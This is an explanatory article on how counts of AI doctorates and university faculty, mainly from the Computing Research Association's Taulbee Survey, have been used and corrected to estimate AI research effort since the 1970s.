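# Counting AI doctorates and university faculty to measure AI research effort since the 1970s

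## Why AI doctorates and professors are counted

Counts of artificial intelligence (AI) doctorates and AI professors serve as a measure of research effort in the field. AI began as a field at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and anyone who wants to extrapolate its progress has to choose something to measure that progress against. Calendar time is easy to use, but it gives a decade in which 200 people work on a problem the same weight as a decade in which 20,000 do. If research effort drives progress, the second decade should count for more, because it contains 200,000 person-years of work and the first contains 2,000.

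That sum is measured in researcher-years. A researcher-year is one person doing research full time for a year, or two people each doing it half time for a year. An effort series is a year-by-year estimate of how much research work went into a field.

Government statisticians use much the same unit and call it a full-time equivalent or person-year. Under the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for research statistics, an employee who spends 30% of the working year on research counts as 0.3, and nobody counts as more than 1. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks for this figure alongside a headcount. Statisticians will miss much of the research done in universities if they count only people whose main job is research, and will overstate it if they count everyone who does any research as a whole researcher.

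### Flows and stocks

Records of researchers measure either flows or stocks. A flow is made up of the people who arrive or leave in a year, such as new PhDs, while a stock is everyone present at one moment, such as all the professors employed at the time.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers in January. During the year, 120 new PhDs join and 50 people, or 5%, retire or move to other work. The stock of researchers in December is 1,070, up 7%. If everyone does research full time, the field has put in about 1,035 researcher-years, the average of the two stocks. If only 80 new PhDs join the next year and 5% of researchers again leave, the number of new doctorates falls by a third, but the stock still grows to just under 1,100. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the fall in doctorates that research effort fell.

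Doubling time is another way to express growth. At a constant annual growth rate g, a quantity doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so a field growing at 7% a year doubles in about 10 years and one growing at 3% in about 23.

### The 2014 estimate

Counts of doctorates and professors don't measure how good the research is. In January 2014 Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argued that forecasters should use "quality-adjusted researcher years". They thought these, along with funding and computing power, were more relevant inputs to AI progress than calendar years. Under this measure, a year's work by someone who produces twice as much useful research as the average researcher counts as two years.

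Muehlhauser and Sinick had no such weights. They instead compared the size of AI with that of computer science, mostly using Microsoft Academic Search, a database of publications. The database had a heading for AI and separate headings for three neighbouring subjects (language and speech, machine learning and pattern recognition, and computer vision), so several of their measures have a narrow and a broad version.

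| Measure | AI alone, as a share of computer science | AI plus the three neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | 8% | 13% |
| Leading conferences | 10% | 16% |
| Publications, 2005–2010 | about 10% | about 20% |
| Authors | 16% | 39% |
| Organizations | 63% | 192% |
| Members of the matching IEEE societies | 8% | – |
| Turing Awards, to 2012 | 13% | – |
| National Science Foundation computing funds, 2011 | 9% | – |

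They concluded from figures like these that AI research amounted to about 10% of computer science research. They checked quality only by the prizes, and suggested that AI research might be about as good as the rest of computer science research because AI researchers had won roughly their share.

The 10% estimate is less certain than the agreement between rows suggests. The funding figure rests on a guess that one of three programs received a third of a $169 million budget. The organization figures don't match the others, and Muehlhauser and Sinick called them a puzzle. The mismatch is probably partly because a university with one AI paper counts as much as one with hundreds, and because adding up four subject headings counts the same university up to four times. The more serious problem is in the second column, where including machine learning, language and vision doubles AI's share of publications.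 Few people today would leave those subjects out. Muehlhauser and Sinick quoted a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 26,700 computer and information researchers in the United States, which would mean about 2,700 AI researchers at 10% and about 5,300 at 20%.

There is still a good argument for working with shares, which they gave in a footnote. Suppose a database records only a fraction F1 of AI research and a fraction F2 of computer science research. AI's measured share of computer science research is then its true share multiplied by F1/F2. If the database is about equally incomplete for both, F1/F2 is close to 1 and most of the error cancels, even though both totals are far too low.

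They said they had not studied the number of AI researchers closely enough to estimate how fast it was growing. As a "very weak proxy" they gave the growth in researchers of every kind in OECD countries, which was 3.3% a year from 1995 to 2005. (They put the doubling time at 23 years, following a US government report; the formula above gives 21.) Other measures in the same post grew faster. AI publications grew by about 50% every five years between 1995 and 2010, which is 8.4% a year. The National Science Foundation budget that included AI rose by 530% between 1996 and 2011, or about 13% a year. Over fifteen years, those three rates would multiply the size of a field by 1.6, 3.4 and 6.3.

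The 10% rule describes AI's share of computer science around 2010 and can't be used to estimate its share today. The missing growth rate has been the more lasting problem.

### Why the growth rate matters

Seven years later, a much more elaborate forecast showed the same gap. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, defining AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. Davidson treated the history of AI as a series of failed trials and estimated how likely future trials were to succeed. The central estimate was 4% when a trial was one calendar year, and 8% when it was a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI.

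The percentage comes from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ sets how much past progress helps or hinders new progress. If φ is below 1, which fits the history of other research fields, A is proportional to the running total of researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in the total then raises A by the same percentage, whether the total is a thousand or a million. A total growing by 11% a year goes through about ten of these 1% increases each year. At 4.3%, the growth rate of US research as a whole between 1930 and 2014, it goes through about four. Davidson set up the two methods to agree at 4.3%, so the jump from 4% to 8% comes from the belief that AI research had grown faster than that.

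None of the sources Davidson reviewed directly gave the growth in the number of AI researchers. They gave headcounts at single points in time, conference attendance and numbers of papers, and implied growth rates from 3% to 21% a year. Davidson preferred 11.4%, the annual growth rate of peer-reviewed AI papers over twenty years, though the number of papers can also grow because each researcher publishes more. With Davidson's other central assumptions unchanged, a growth rate of 3% gives a 3.2% chance of AGI by 2036, and a rate of 21% gives an 11% chance.

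A model like this uses only percentage growth, so a count that includes a fifth of all AI researchers every year works as well as a complete one. But if the count includes a fifth of them in 1980 and half in 2000, the improvement in coverage alone looks like growth of nearly 5% a year.

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) modelled AI output over five decades as the product of computing resources to the power 0.2 and labor to the power 0.8. Doubling labor therefore raises output by 74%, while doubling computing raises it by only 15%. Because labor matters so much in the model, a count of AI researchers would be preferable, but they used the number of Americans working as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. They accepted that this was far too broad, but they too relied on the argument that an overstatement does no harm as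 long as it stays proportionate. That requires AI to have kept a constant share of the occupation for fifty years, which is a strong assumption.

By 2026, measures of research effort included computing as well as people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) combine human researchers, the computing used for experiments and the computing used to run AI systems as researchers, weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. The number of human researchers is still hard to measure. Outside estimates suggest that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but many of those people do no research. Older records remain useful because Cunningham and colleagues want to use past data on human labor to calibrate the effect of AI labor. They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth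 rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of effort, so doubling the figure for effort growth by mistake would halve the estimated return.

### What a doctorate stands for

Companies publish little about who does their research, and what they do publish rarely goes back far. Universities have kept records all along, and each PhD has a date, an institution and a dissertation title. In the United States, the *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, run by the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, has covered everyone who receives a research doctorate from an accredited institution every year since the academic year 1958, two years after the Dartmouth conference. It counted 58,131 doctorates in all fields in 2024, after average growth of 3.0% a year since 1958. AI doctorates have to grow faster than that baseline for AI to gain ground on research in general.

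An AI doctorate can be interpreted in several ways, the simplest being as a finished piece of research. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* defines a research doctorate as one that requires a dissertation or an equivalent project. Under this interpretation, 100 AI doctorates represent 100 completed projects, and the count shows when each project was completed but not when the work was done.

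A doctorate also represents several years of student labor. The OECD tells statisticians to count doctoral students engaged in research as researchers, though it is wary of including those without a salary or grant. Larivière (2011), in *On the shoulders of students*, matched the names of all 27,393 people enrolled in Quebec's doctoral programs between 2000 and 2007 against the author lists of journal papers from the province. Doctoral students had contributed to about a third of the papers, with a higher share in the natural and medical sciences than in the social sciences and humanities. They did less than a third of the work, since most scientific papers have several authors, and the study covers all disciplines, not AI specifically. Even so, a measure of research effort that leaves out students will miss a good deal of it.

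If each student spends five years on research, 100 doctorates awarded in 2000 represent 500 researcher-years, nearly all from the late 1990s. This total excludes students who never finish. Larivière cites national figures showing that Canada had more than 32,000 doctoral students in 2003 and produced just over 3,800 doctorates, roughly eight students for each degree. Slow progress, part-time study, dropouts and rising enrolment all raise that ratio.

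Finally, a new PhD may enter the field. NCSES describes each year's graduates as an addition to the supply of *prospective* researchers. Only about a third of Quebec's PhD graduates went on to join a university faculty, according to a provincial report that Larivière cites. The others may have done research elsewhere or none at all. If all 100 graduates in the example stayed in AI research for thirty years, they would supply 3,000 researcher-years, six times what they put in as students. If most of them left, they would supply a small fraction of that. The student years can be added to the career years because they fall at different times, but adding the dissertations as well would count the student years twice.

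### What a professor stands for

A count of professors measures a stock, because each professor supplies research time for as long as they hold the post. It also includes people whom a doctorate count misses, such as statisticians or psychologists who take up AI in mid-career. But professors also teach, sit on committees and supervise students, so the OECD treats their research as a part-time activity. If professors spend 40% of their time on research, 1,000 of them supply 400 researcher-years a year.

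Supervision makes professors' research time harder to estimate. A professor who helps with a student's experiment is teaching and doing research at once, and the OECD concedes that the border between the two is hard to find. Larivière reviews studies of Norwegian academics which found that, in the natural and medical sciences, those who supervised students on projects close to their own work were more productive than those who did not. So it would be a mistake to count all supervision as time taken away from research.

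### The records

Counts of AI doctorates and professors come from three kinds of records. The first is department surveys, mainly the Taulbee Survey, in which computing departments in the United States and Canada report their new PhDs and faculty each year. The second is dissertation and degree records, including the federal census of doctorates, which let researchers count AI degrees without relying on departments to answer a questionnaire. The third is data on individual professors, whom researchers can sort by what they work on. The Taulbee Survey is the natural place to start because departments assign each new PhD to a research area, and AI has been one of the choices for decades.

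## How the Taulbee Survey counts computing PhDs

The Computing Research Association (CRA), an organisation of computing departments, research laboratories and professional societies, runs the Taulbee Survey. The survey covers all of computing, with AI as one of many research areas. If a department doesn't respond, its AI doctorates are missing from both the total and the AI count.

### From the list of departments to the published total

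CRA starts with a list of departments, which for many years was the Forsythe List. Andrews (1997), in *New Enrollment in Ph.D. Programs Drops*, defines it as the departments in the United States and Canada that grant a PhD in computer science or computer engineering. The list excludes hundreds of departments that award only lower degrees. It also excludes departments of statistics, linguistics and psychology, even if some of their doctoral students work on AI.

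In the 1990s CRA mailed a questionnaire to every department on the list each September and counted the replies that arrived by about the end of January. The form is now online, but the calendar has hardly changed. For the *Taulbee Survey 2025*, each unit (a department, school or college that answers the survey) named a "data liaison", who then received a link in the autumn and passed each section of the form to a staff member who could fill it in. CRA closed the main survey in February 2026.

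For each new PhD, units report the graduate's gender, ethnicity, citizenship, research area and first job, according to a Computing Research Association (2011) presentation to graduate schools. In the federal census of doctorates, by contrast, graduates classify their own field.

A single Taulbee report mixes data from two academic years. The 2025 report gives PhDs awarded and total enrollment for 2024–25, but new students for 2025–26. The reports from the 1970s used calendar years, so combining them with later reports can shift a count by several months.

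Departments also predict how many PhDs they will award the following year, and they nearly always guess too high. For 2009–10 they predicted 2,009 and awarded 1,772, according to CRA's *Undergraduate CS Degree Production Rises; Doctoral Production Steady* (2011). CRA calls the ratio of awarded to predicted PhDs the "optimism ratio". It was 0.88 that year and ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 over the five years to 2010. A research effort series that uses a prediction for its latest year will probably overstate that year's effort.

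### From Orrin Taulbee to CRA

Orrin Taulbee, of the University of Pittsburgh, ran the survey until 1984 for the Computer Science Board, which later became CRA. Andrews dates the first survey to 1970, but CRA's web page on the survey, *CRA Taulbee Survey*, gives 1974. The dates are compatible because, as CRA noted in its report for 2010–11, the figures for the early 1970s are retrospective.

Taulbee worked with Samuel Conte of Purdue University in the 1970s. Their report for 1975–76, *Production and employment of Ph.D.'s in computer science—1976*, covers 60 departments. For the next report, *Production and employment of Ph.D.'s in computer science 1977 and 1978*, they again asked department chairmen for the figures. According to Denning's *Eating Our Seed Corn* (1981), the number of PhD-granting departments in the United States grew from 60 in 1975 to 77 in 1980.

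In the early 1980s, Kent Curtis of the National Science Foundation (NSF) described gaps in the early survey in *Computer Manpower*. Taulbee and Conte surveyed only departments with "computer science" in their name, so they missed computer engineering departments and students who specialised in computing within a mathematics or business department. NSF's own figures had a different gap, because NSF classified joint departments by the first subject in their names. It therefore counted the departments of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT and Berkeley as electrical engineering. That would be a serious omission in any history of AI, since MIT was one of the field's main centres.

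David Gries of Cornell University and Dorothy Marsh wrote the reports for the late 1980s. *The 1986-7 Taulbee survey* (Gries and Marsh, 1988) reported that all 123 computer science departments took part. That year's survey was also the first to include computer engineering, with 22 American departments. *The 1987-8 Taulbee Survey report* (Gries and Marsh, 1989) included 34. Gries and Marsh kept the computer engineering figures separate at first so that readers could compare computer science with earlier years, but they planned to merge the two later. The 625 PhDs in *The 1988-89 Taulbee survey report* (Gries and Marsh, 1990) are therefore for computer science only, whereas the totals CRA published from the mid-1990s include both fields.

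CRA widened the survey again in 2007–08, when it added 19 information schools, which study how people organise and use information. Zweben (2009), in *Upward Trend in Undergraduate CS Enrollment; Doctoral Production Continues at Peak Levels*, reported 1,877 PhDs for that year, 77 of them in information. The previous year's survey would have missed nearly all of those 77. The total rose by 5.7% from the year before, or by 1.4% if the 77 are excluded.

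There is a less obvious break around 1985. *Computing the Future*, a 1992 National Academies report on computer science research, compared the Taulbee totals with three federal series. Its Taulbee figures came from a summary by Taulbee up to 1984 and from the subsequent surveys after that. Between 1984 and 1986 the Taulbee total rose by 61%, from 256 to 412, while the federal series rose by only 35% to 37%. One possible reason is that Taulbee's summary left out Canada, since its title begins "Annual U.S. Summaries", though the report described the whole series as covering both countries. Gries may also have been better at getting replies. In either case, part of the growth probably came from changes in the survey rather than from universities awarding more PhDs.

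From 1981 to 1989, computer science PhDs grew by 13.3% a year in the Taulbee Survey and by 10.0% a year in the federal *Survey of Earned Doctorates*. The committee could not fully explain the discrepancies between the series. It used the federal survey for its own analysis, partly because that survey treats all fields alike.

### Total PhDs since the 1970s

For the 1970s, the first two rows of the table below use a federal count of American doctorates, *Computer sciences degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient*, instead of Taulbee totals. That count doubled between 1970 and 1975 and then stayed close to 200 for the rest of the decade.

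Around 1980, still only about 250 people a year were earning PhDs, according to a 1999 study of the computing workforce by CRA. Companies were hiring students before they finished, and fewer than half of new PhDs took faculty jobs. NSF and industry responded by paying for equipment and supporting doctoral students, and universities created more faculty posts. By 1990, the number of PhDs had reached about 1,000 a year. CRA describes this as a fourfold increase, but the later figure almost certainly includes computer engineering and the earlier one doesn't. Some of the growth was real, since Gries and Marsh (1992), in *The 1990-91 Taulbee survey report*, found a significant rise in PhDs from computer science departments alone.

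The total reached a record 1,113 in 1992, according to *Ph.D. Enrollment Up for the Third Straight Year* (Dexter and Morris, 1999). It then gradually fell to 881 in 2000, the lowest in more than ten years, according to a summary of the survey by SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based economic development. Growth then resumed. CRA counted 1,032 PhDs for 2003–04, and Zweben (2008), in *Ph.D. Production Exceeds 1,700; Undergraduate Enrollment Trends Still Unclear*, counted 1,775 for three years later, an increase of 72%. The total levelled off from then until at least 2011. The latest figures are from *Doctoral Programs*, a chapter of CRA's 2025 report.

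| Academic year | Fields counted | PhDs reported | Departments or units answering | Doctoral students enrolled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | Computer science, US only | 107 | Federal count | – | *Computer sciences degrees awarded* |
| 1974–75 | Computer science, US only | 213 | Federal count | – | *Computer sciences degrees awarded* |
| 1980–81 | Computer science | 230 | – | – | National Academies |
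| 1986–87 | Computer science | 466 | 123 of 123 (100%) | – | National Academies; Gries and Marsh |
| 1988–89 | Computer science | 625 | – | – | Gries and Marsh |
| 1994–95 | Plus computer engineering | 1,006 | About 91% | – | Andrews |
| 1997–98 | Same | 933 | 144 of 186 (77%) | 7,119 | Dexter and Morris |
| 2000–01 | Same | 912 | 173 | 8,810 | SSTI |
| 2003–04 | Same | 1,032 | 189 | – | CRA |
| 2006–07 | Same | 1,775 | 186 of 234 (79%) | 13,506 | Zweben |
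| 2007–08 | Plus information | 1,877 | 192 of 264 (73%) | – | Zweben |
| 2009–10 | Same | 1,772 | 74% | – | CRA; CRA |
| 2024–25 | Same | 2,198 | 141 of 226 (62%); 109 gave PhD figures | 19,052 | CRA; CRA |

Even CRA's own summaries need careful reading. *CRA Taulbee Trends* reported in 2005 that computer science departments in the United States had awarded between 1,000 and 1,100 PhDs a year in the early and mid-1990s, and that the number had since settled at around 800. But the whole 1994–95 survey, which also covered Canada and computer engineering, counted only 1,006. The higher figures probably cover all the departments in the survey, in which case part of the apparent fall comes from comparing two different groups.

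Enrollment and new PhDs both grew by about 90% between 1997–98 and 2006–07, and in both years there were 7.6 students for every new PhD. The ratio was higher in 2024–25, at 8.7, partly because 141 units reported their enrollment but only 109 reported their PhDs.

### Correcting for departments that don't answer

Dividing the number of reported PhDs by the response rate gives an accurate total only if the missing departments award as many PhDs, on average, as the ones that answer. In 1995 CRA staff telephoned the 9% of departments that had not replied, and their calls make it possible to check this assumption. Andrews reports that these departments had awarded 73 PhDs, which raised the total for 1994–95 from 1,006 to 1,079. Dividing 1,006 by 0.91 gives about 1,105, which is 26 too many.

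The error can be written as a formula. Let R be the number of PhDs reported and r the response rate. Let k be the average number of PhDs at a missing department, divided by the average at a department that answered. The true total T is then:

T = R × (1 + k × (1 − r) / r)

If k is 1, the formula reduces to the simple correction, R/r. In 1995, k was about 0.73, so the missing departments produced fewer PhDs on average than the others, but not a negligible number.

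The choice of k matters more when fewer departments answer. At a response rate of 91%, the simple correction is about 2% higher than the true total. At 70%, 1,000 reported PhDs become 1,429 with the simple correction and 1,313 with k = 0.73, a gap of 9%. For 2007–08, the same two corrections raise the count from 1,877 PhDs to about 2,580 and 2,390.

The figure of 0.73 comes from one year in which few departments were missing, so it shouldn't be treated as a constant. If nearly a third of departments don't answer, the missing group may include more large ones, which would raise k. The value of k also depends on which kinds of department are missing. Zweben's response rates for 2007–08 imply that the 72 missing departments were 32 American computer science departments, 20 computer engineering departments, 10 Canadian departments and 10 information schools. Computer engineering is a particular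 problem because many programs belong to joint departments with electrical engineering and keep no separate records. Correcting each group separately, using its own response rate and number of PhDs, would be better. American computer science departments are the safest group for comparisons over long periods, since their response rate was 83% in 2007–08, against 38% for computer engineering.

Correcting for nonresponse changes the growth rate more than the choice of correction does. Between 1994–95 and 2006–07, reported PhDs grew by 4.8% a year. The corrected rate is 5.8% if k is 0.73 in both years, and 6.0% with the simple correction. The uncorrected figures understate growth by about a percentage point a year because the response rate fell from 91% to 79% over the period.

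Some errors can make the count too high. Andrews (1994), in *Ph.D.s Holding Steady*, noted that some departments had trouble separating their computer engineering PhDs from those in electrical engineering, and thought that the totals for the previous few years had been slightly too high. Correcting for missing departments would not remove degrees that belonged to another field.

The survey's response rate fell from 64% in 2020 to 50% in 2024. It rose to 62% in 2025 only because CRA cut the list of invited units from 314 to 226. The number of units that responded fell from 157 to 141, which would have been 45% of the old list. Only 109 units reported PhDs in 2025, or 48% of the shorter list.

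### The 63-unit cohort

Before 2025, CRA usually showed trends by adding up the figures from every unit that answered in each year. Suppose ten departments each award ten PhDs every year, and nine of them answer the survey one year and eight the next. The reported total falls from 90 to 80, or 11%, although the departments awarded the same number of PhDs in both years.

In the 2025 report, CRA largely switched to longitudinal cohorts, which are fixed groups of units that answered in every year compared. The cohort for doctoral trends consists of 63 units that reported both enrollment and degrees, in at least one computing field, every year from 2020 to 2025. Using a fixed group removes the false rises and falls caused by units entering or leaving the survey. These were a concern because CRA suspects that larger and more research-intensive units answer more regularly.

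The 63 units awarded 897 computer science doctorates in 2020 and 1,351 in 2025, an increase of 50.6%, or 8.5% a year. The 2025 figure was a record for the group and 16.1% higher than the year before. All the units that answered in 2025 reported 1,909 computer science doctorates, which is still an incomplete national count.

Enrollment can be used to roughly estimate how many doctorates are missing from the count. The cohort had 10,056 computer science doctoral students in 2025, or about 7.4 for each doctorate it awarded. All the units that answered had 16,989. At the same ratio, they would have awarded about 2,280 doctorates, some 370 more than they reported. Doctorates from units that didn't answer at all would add to that gap.

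The cohort's growth rate is more useful than its size, but it may not match the growth rate of the whole field. Units with more than 100 faculty and research staff make up 24% of the cohort, compared with 15% of all the units that answered. Units with 25 or fewer make up 6% of the cohort and 16% of all the units that answered. If large units have grown faster than small ones, the cohort overstates growth. It also includes only two Canadian units and no separate computer engineering units.

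A fixed group also misses growth from new programs. That may not matter much over five years, but it would make the method unusable over fifty. A cohort fixed in the mid-1970s would have had at most about 60 departments, fewer than half of the 123 computer science departments that existed in 1986–87. The method is therefore good for measuring recent growth but can't replace the older totals.

### Fewer new students

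The number of new computer science doctoral students in the cohort fell by 15% in 2025, to 1,446, even though international applications to the cohort's doctoral programs rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025 and domestic ones by 44%. In *Taulbee Survey 2025*, CRA expects the smaller intake to reduce the number of PhDs awarded in the early 2030s.

That delay fits what departments have reported before. In the 1997–98 survey, the average time to a PhD was almost exactly five years, and Zweben used a five-year lag to compare new students with later graduates. Andrews reported that the number of new doctoral students fell by almost 25% in 1995. Five years later, the survey recorded its low of 881 PhDs, 12% below the total for 1994–95. Lower response rates probably account for some of that decline, but its timing is consistent with a five-year lag.

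CRA also suggests that the 2025 record may be at or near the peak, but the cohort's intake gives some reason to doubt that. About 1,230 new students started in 2020 and 1,714 in 2021, so with a five-year lag the larger group would finish around 2026. After a dip, intake returned to about 1,700 in 2024. PhD numbers could therefore stay high, or even rise, for several years before they fall. The departments' predictions suggest roughly no change in the following year. In the 2025 survey, 86 units expected to award an average of 23.3 PhDs each the next year, while the 109 units that reported their latest PhDs averaged 20.2. Allowing for the departments' usual optimism, that prediction would mean an average of between 19 and 22 per unit.

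The fall in doctorates will probably be more gradual than the 15% drop in intake, because students who start together finish over several years. Enrollment will respond sooner. It was still rising in 2025, when the cohort had a record 10,056 computer science doctoral students, but several more small intakes would reduce student research well before they reduced the number of doctorates.

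## How the survey decided which PhDs were in AI

The Taulbee Survey counts a PhD as an AI doctorate if the graduate's department picked AI from a list of research areas, which CRA calls specialties. The count therefore depends on what else was on the list and how often departments left the choice blank. CRA changed the list between the 2006–07 and 2007–08 surveys. In the published figures, AI doctorates fell by 4% or rose by 27% between those two years, depending on which headings a reader adds up.

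### A question that came and went

Taulbee and Conte's report for 1975–76 broke down degrees by specialty, according to its abstract. Neither that abstract nor the one for their report on 1977 and 1978 gives a number for AI, so the counts below begin much later.

It is unclear when the survey dropped the question. The abstracts of *The 1984-1985 Taulbee survey* and of Gries and Marsh's report on 1986–87 mention the production and employment of PhDs but not their specialties. This is weak evidence that the question had been dropped by then, since an abstract of one or two sentences could easily omit a table. The survey had certainly dropped it by the early 1990s, because Andrews described the specialties in the 1993–94 report as new information.

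CRA brought the question back after its 1994 conference for heads of computing departments at Snowbird, Utah. The conference had shown a need for more detail on supply and demand, including the subfields in which students were writing dissertations. Some department chairs were dismayed when the questionnaire grew from four pages to ten, though part of the increase came from a roomier layout.

The first time CRA asked, many departments could not say what their graduates had specialised in, so the rows and columns of the specialty table added up to different totals. Andrews thought the list of specialties might need refining. A year later Andrews found no significant change in the mix of specialties. Even so, 1993–94 would be a poor starting point for a growth rate.

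### What the lists put under AI

CRA's *Production Tables* for 1995–96 have ten headings, including "Artificial Intelligence/Robotics" and "Other/Unknown". The tables CRA published in March 1998 and its *2006-2007 Taulbee Survey* (2008) have the same ten. Judging by the labels alone, AI counts from those years should therefore be comparable.

For 2007–08, CRA doubled the list to twenty headings, partly to suit the information schools that had just joined the survey. AI now had a heading to itself, and robotics moved to a new one, "Robotics/Vision". Security, human-computer interaction and biomedical informatics also got their own headings.

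The survey's heading was still "Artificial Intelligence" in 2010–11. It had become "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning" by the time Bizot, CRA's director of statistics and evaluation, pooled the surveys from 2012 to 2018 in *Expanding the Pipeline*. Bizot gives no date for the change, but CRA probably made it during those seven years.

None of these lists has a heading for language processing or data mining, and the older ones don't mention machine learning either. The headings suggest where theses on these subjects probably went:

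| Thesis subject | Up to 2006–07 | From 2007–08 | After machine learning joined the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | AI/Robotics, or the area of application | AI, or the area of application | AI/Machine Learning |
| Computer vision | AI/Robotics or Graphics/Human Interfaces | Robotics/Vision | Robotics/Vision |
| Language processing | AI/Robotics | AI, or Databases/Information Retrieval | AI/Machine Learning, or Databases/Information Retrieval |
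| Data mining | Databases/Information Systems or AI/Robotics | Databases/Information Retrieval or AI | Databases/Information Retrieval or AI/Machine Learning |

Computer vision is the hardest area to place before 2007–08. The University of Washington's *Research Areas of Ph.D. Graduates, 1989-1999* grouped it with computer graphics and animation, and listed AI separately. A department organised like that would probably have reported its vision theses under "Graphics/Human Interfaces", while a department with its vision researchers in an AI laboratory would have reported them under AI. Washington also grouped "intelligent Internet systems" with databases, so some work that sounds like AI may have been counted under databases.

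The later tables put an upper limit on how much data mining PhDs could add to the AI total. For 2010–11, departments reported 106 PhDs in databases and information retrieval, compared with 253 in AI and robotics/vision together. If all 106 had written on data mining, adding them would raise the total by 42%. The real figure must be considerably lower, since much database research has nothing to do with AI.

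### AI doctorates by year

Most of the annual figures after the change of list come from three CRA reports with the main title *Computing Degree and Enrollment Trends* (Zweben 2009, CRA 2010 and Zweben 2012). The figures for 2009–10 are the four-year totals in CRA's *Taulbee In-Depth* minus the figures for the three years those reports cover. For 2022–23, Inside Higher Ed reported AI's share but not the number of AI doctorates.

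| Academic year | AI heading | AI PhDs | Robotics/vision PhDs | Other or unknown | All PhDs | AI, % of all PhDs | AI, % of PhDs with a known specialty | AI plus robotics/vision, % of PhDs with a known specialty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 | AI/Robotics | 201 | – | 422 | 1,775 | 11.3 | 14.9 | – | CRA |
| 2007–08 | AI | 192 | 63 | 377 | 1,877 | 10.2 | 12.8 | 17.0 | Zweben |
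| 2008–09 | AI | 165 | 65 | 398 | 1,747 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 17.0 | CRA |
| 2009–10 | AI | 165 or more | 61 or more | 393 | 1,772 | 9.3 or more | 12.0 or more | 16.4 or more | CRA |
| 2010–11 | AI | 193 | 60 | 344 | 1,782 | 10.8 | 13.4 | 17.6 | Zweben |
| 2011–12 to 2017–18 | AI/Machine Learning | 1,476 | 541 | 3,328 | 12,968 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 19.6 | Bizot |
| 2022–23 | AI/Machine Learning | – | – | – | – | – | 28 | – | Inside Higher Ed |

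The 2009–10 figures are minimums because the four-year totals, 715 PhDs in AI and 249 in robotics/vision, leave out graduates of unknown gender, who earned 2.3% of the PhDs with a known specialty. If the same share of AI graduates was left out, the true four-year total for AI was about 732 PhDs, including about 182 in 2009–10.

The number of AI doctorates barely changed between 2007–08 and 2010–11, going from 192 to 193, while robotics/vision doctorates fell from 63 to 60. AI was the most common specialty in 2010–11, followed by software engineering and networking.

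The dip to 165 in 2008–09 probably doesn't mean much. The total number of computing PhDs fell by 6.9% that year, and CRA warned against reading a one-year change in specialties as a shift in emphasis. With only about 1,400 graduates whose specialty is known, chance alone would typically move AI's share by about a percentage point either way.

The shares also provide a check on MIRI's estimate that AI made up about 10% of computer science research around 2010. AI accounted for 9% to 11% of all PhDs and 12% to 13% of those with a known specialty. Including robotics and vision raises the second range to about 17%. This is a smaller increase than in the publication data, where adding neighbouring subjects doubled AI's share. The difference is probably partly because the narrow doctorate count already included language processing and most machine learning.

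### PhDs without a specialty

In 2006–07, the survey listed nearly a quarter of all PhDs under "Other/Unknown". Counting none of them as AI gives 201 AI doctorates. Dividing them among fields in the same proportions as the other PhDs gives 264, or 31% more.

A formula covers both cases and anything in between. Let A be the number of PhDs reported in AI, K the number with a known specialty and U the number without one. Let q be AI's share of the U group divided by its share of the K group. Then:

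AI doctorates = A × (1 + q × U / K)

For 2006–07, A is 201, K is 1,353 and U is 422. If q is 0, none of the 422 were in AI, and if q is 1, AI was as common among them as among the rest.

The right value depends on why a graduate was in the column. We can't infer anything about a thesis from a blank answer, so AI should be about as common among the blanks as elsewhere. If a department chose "other" because no heading fitted, the graduate was probably not in AI, because AI had a heading.

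The survey's employment data help to separate the two groups. In 2006–07, departments gave no first job for 189 of the 422, or 45%, compared with 10% of the graduates with a known specialty. Departments seem to have reported almost nothing about a large share of the graduates in this column. If these nearly empty records explain the whole excess of missing jobs, there would be about 164 of them, and the other 258 graduates would have worked in areas that weren't on the list. If 14.9% of the 164 were in AI, they add 24 doctorates, for a total of about 225. That corresponds to a q of 0.39.

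The same calculation gives q between 0.32 and 0.40 for 2007–08, 2008–09 and 2010–11. From 2007–08 the column heading is "Other", but it evidently still includes the unknowns. So 225 is a better central estimate for 2006–07 than 264, though it could be too low. Some departments may have known a graduate's job but not their specialty, and a few may have put AI theses under "other" because they also involved linguistics or biology.

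This choice affects the level of the series much more than its growth. The share of PhDs without a specialty stayed between 19% and 24% from 2006–07 to 2010–11. From 2007–08 to 2010–11, the count rises from 192 to 193 if q is 0 and falls from 240 to 239 if q is 1.

Changing denominators partway through a series causes a bigger error. Inside Higher Ed reported the 28% for 2022–23 as a share of all computing doctorates, but CRA's *The CRA Taulbee Survey* puts AI and machine learning at "more than a quarter" of doctorates with a *known* area. Comparing 28% with AI's 11.3% of all PhDs in 2006–07 suggests growth by a factor of 2.5. AI's share of PhDs with a known area in 2006–07 was 14.9%, which gives a factor of 1.9. If departments left out specialties as often in 2022–23 as in earlier years, the PhDs they reported in AI were only about 21% or 22% of the total.

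### Joining the old list to the new one

The survey has no exact continuation of "AI/Robotics" after 2006–07. AI alone leaves out robotics, which the old heading included. AI plus robotics/vision probably includes too much, because some departments had been reporting vision theses under graphics. Zweben used this wider count to report that AI/robotics had overtaken operating systems and networks as the largest area in 2007–08, with 255 PhDs to 217. AI alone had 192.

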